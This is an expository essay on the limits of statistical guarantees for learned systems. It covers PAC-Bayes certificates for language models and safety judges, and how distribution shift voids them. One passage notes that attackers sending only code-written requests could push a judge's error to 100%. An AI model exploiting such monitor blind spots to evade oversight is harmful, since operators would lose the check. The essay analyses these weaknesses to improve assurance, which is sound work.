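Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, shows a limit on every method that learns to predict a yes-or-no label from examples. For any such method and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of inputs and labels for which the method's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by more than aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes n.

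For example, suppose half of all inputs come from group 1, a quarter from group 2, an eighth from group 3 and so on. Group 1 contains 100 equally common inputs, group 2 contains 10,000, group 3 contains 100 million, and each later group contains the square of the number in the group before it. Each input's label is fixed by a coin flip. A learner that memorizes every label it sees will eventually see any given input, so its error rate tends to zero. But on inputs it hasn't seen, it is right only half the time on average, and no other method could do better. After a million examples, it has seen groups 1 and 2 and almost none of the rest, so its error rate is about 12.5%. Halving that takes about ten billion examples, and halving it again takes about a billion billion.

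The distribution in this theorem stays the same as the sample grows. In many other lower bounds, the worst distribution changes with the sample size. Antos and Lugosi find those bounds unsatisfactory because the error could still fall exponentially fast for every fixed distribution. Their objection is fair when the question is learning speed, but a certificate must also hold in the changing worst case, because the analyst has one sample and doesn't know which distribution produced it. Devroye concludes that any useful limit on the error requires assumptions about the distribution, just as contraction rates depend on smoothness.

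### Quantities that a sample can't bound

Suppose an analyst wants an upper limit on the average loss that a system causes, and 1,000 recorded losses all lie between $0 and $1. If the system also had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, the average would rise to about $100,000, but 99% of samples of this size would contain no such loss and look the same as before. A method that reports a limit of a few dollars for such samples would therefore almost always be wrong about this system.

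Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general theorem of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. In *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, Chen (2023) uses it to show that, without further restrictions, no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity.

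A finite sample can bound the average loss if the maximum loss is known. For example, if losses range from $0 to $1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence, from 1,000 independent observations, that the true average is at most 4 cents above the observed one. A sample can therefore bound the probability of harm, which is an average of zeros and ones, but it can bound the expected severity only if severity has a known maximum.

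Some quantities can be bounded on only one side. In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) shows that an analyst can be 95% confident that a density has at least three peaks, for example, but generally can't set an upper limit. The method uses a band around the observed cumulative distribution function that contains the true one with 95% probability. For 1,000 observations, a standard band extends 4.3 percentage points either way. If every distribution in the band has at least three peaks, the true distribution does too, provided the band contains it. But the band also contains distributions with hundreds of extra peaks too small for the sample to reveal, so it gives no upper limit. Another of Donoho's examples is the number of terms in the true model, for which data can establish a minimum but not a maximum.

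Such a question can still be answered in the limit. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that data can reveal whether a density has a single peak if the decisions only have to be right from some sample size onward, though the analyst never learns whether that size has been reached.

### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

A more modest aim is to certify how well a predictor will do on new cases from the same source as the sample. PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", do this even if every hypothesis is false. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and choose a prior P before seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over the hypotheses then satisfies

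$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \text{observed loss}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Both losses are averages over hypotheses drawn from Q, which may be the Bayesian posterior or any other distribution. With a KL term of 1,000 nats, 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the square root is 0.071. A predictor that errs on 10% of the sample then has a certified error rate of at most 17.1%.

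This bound is a slightly looser version of the one Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. With the same figures, their version certifies 14.8%, or 1% if the predictor makes no errors on the sample.

The KL term is easiest to explain when Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, which makes the term −ln P(h). A hypothesis picked in advance is unlikely to do much better on the sample than it does in general. We can set a margin for each hypothesis so that the chance of its sample performance beating its general performance by more than the margin is at most δP(h). These chances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the margins hold at once, including that of whichever hypothesis the analyst later selects. Hypotheses with smaller P(h) need wider margins, which is why the term grows as P(h)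 shrinks. The argument doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true.

Choosing a classifier by the bound also works better than choosing by the posterior in Grünwald and Langford's classification example. The posterior favors a bad classifier that makes no errors on m examples but has a prior probability of about $2^{-0.4m}$. However large m is, the tighter bound certifies only that this classifier's error rate is at most about 24%, and its true rate is 20%. The good classifier's certified error rate tends to its true rate of 10% as m grows, so an analyst who chose the classifier with the lowest certified error would end up with the good one.

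### Rare harms

An error rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for a spam filter, but catastrophic harms must be far rarer. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n harmless trials the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. The table compares a test of a finished system on new data with a PAC-Bayes certificate based on the system's own training data.

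| Harm rate to certify, with 95% confidence | Harmless trials in a fresh test | Harmless training examples, if the KL term is 1,000 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 billion |

These figures hold for any cause of harm, but nobody can run three million independent trials of an event that might happen once. Any assurance about such an event has to come from assumptions about how the harm would arise, and those assumptions are themselves part of a model that may be wrong.

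### Certificates for language models

For large neural networks, these bounds were long vacuous, meaning they guaranteed no better performance than random guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the very large number of parameters. The usual remedy is a prior that favours models that compress to short files, since a file of L bits then adds roughly 0.69L nats to the bound's complexity term.

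*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first useful bounds for language-model pretraining. The model is a compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Treating whole documents as the independent examples, the paper certifies that the model is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The compression was so severe that the model often wrote ungrammatical text.

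In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) base their bounds on the number of tokens, which is far larger than the number of documents. For LLaMA2 models stored at 2 bits per parameter, they certified an error rate of at most 47.5% with 7 billion parameters and 58.3% with 70 billion. The guarantee applies to new draws of the next token in the sample's existing contexts, not to new contexts. They argue that a good bound still requires real generalisation, because many continuations are usually possible. They also report that, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound closely tracks performance on other tasks. The estimate is therefore a useful indicator of that performance, but the certificate doesn't cover those tasks.

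Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. They bound the log loss, again with fixed contexts. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the certified loss is about 3.8. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 7 and 45 equally likely tokens, respectively, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

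*Requential Coding* (2026), by Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, improved this further with shorter descriptions. A "student" model trains on text it generates, while a "teacher" trained on real data selects which samples to use. Anyone with the student's starting point and random seed can rebuild the student from the list of selections, which is short when the two models make similar predictions. The resulting bounds for billion-parameter models are the tightest so far and improve with model size. They apply to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the usual way.

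Bounds also exist for models adapted to particular tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then transferred its skills to a copy with a very compact set of changes. The certified accuracy was within 6–11% of the copy's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51%.

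Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges, which are models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe, are the closest to the guardrail proposals. Encoding the adaptation of an existing judge can take as few as 80 bits. At that length, the penalty is about one percentage point with the 300,567 examples of the BeaverTails benchmark, and about 21 points with a benchmark of 792. On BeaverTails, the certified error rates of five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Nearly all of that is error on the sample, so more data of the same kind would hardly lower these rates. The guarantee also requires the original judge to be independent of the certification examples, which is hard to check when a benchmark is public.

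### When deployment differs from the sample

All these certificates assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Suppose a judge is wrong on every request written in code and on no others, and these make up 0.1% of requests from that source. A large enough sample would certify an error rate close to 0.1%. If attackers then send only requests written in code, the error rate rises to 100%.

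When the mix of cases changes, the error rate can't rise more than tenfold if no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common. But this limit doesn't apply to kinds of cases that never occurred in the sample, and we can't tell from the sample which kinds are missing.

Many ordinary changes end the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues list changes to the monitored model, its decoding settings, its system prompt (its standing instructions) and the mix of prompts. Zhu, Alur and Kang exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools. An agent that acts on the world can also change the source of its own data.

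New labelled data can restore a certificate. If nobody used those data to choose the model, there is no KL penalty, and 1,000 examples are enough to certify the model's error rate on the new source to within 4 percentage points. But the operator has to know that conditions have changed and get correct labels before relying on the system, and there are no labels for the consequences of an action that nobody has tried.

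### Would a Bayesian model notice?

Supporters of Bayesian world models argue that these models would at least flag unfamiliar conditions. In a standard example, a conventionally trained network meant to distinguish types of tank learns to distinguish night from day instead. A posterior would keep both the tank pattern and the lighting pattern, and its forecast would become uncertain when they disagreed.

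Critics answer that nothing guarantees this. With a prior over network weights, the posterior should behave much like a large collection of separately trained networks, most of which may rely on the same misleading cue. They add that anyone with a better prior could build it into ordinary training. Supporters reply that a posterior might do the work of an enormous collection of networks with modest resources, and that guarantees about it may be easier to prove.

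The disagreement depends on the prior. Suppose all the training photographs of one type of tank were taken by day and all those of the other by night, so that a rule based on shape and a rule based on brightness fit equally well. If the two rules have equal prior probability, the forecast for a tank of the first type photographed at night is 50%, a clear warning. If the brightness rule is 20 bits shorter and the prior halves a rule's probability for each extra bit, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the wrong type, and the forecast gives no warning. More photographs of the same kind would not change the odds in either case.

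The critics therefore seem right that Bayesian updating alone doesn't provide the warning, which depends on a prior that the training data can't correct. The experiments with shifted inputs also support this view, since accurately sampled Bayesian networks did worse than a single conventional one. The supporters' claim is still plausible for a prior deliberately chosen to keep several explanations under consideration.

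Supporters also suggest checking the world model's forecasts while the system runs and shutting the system down when one fails. A world model may stay reliable in situations that are new to the agent it monitors. In chess, for example, the rules are much easier to learn than good play, and a position that is new to the player may be routine for a model of the rules. The check works with any model that makes testable forecasts, Bayesian or not. But it responds only after a forecast has failed, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.
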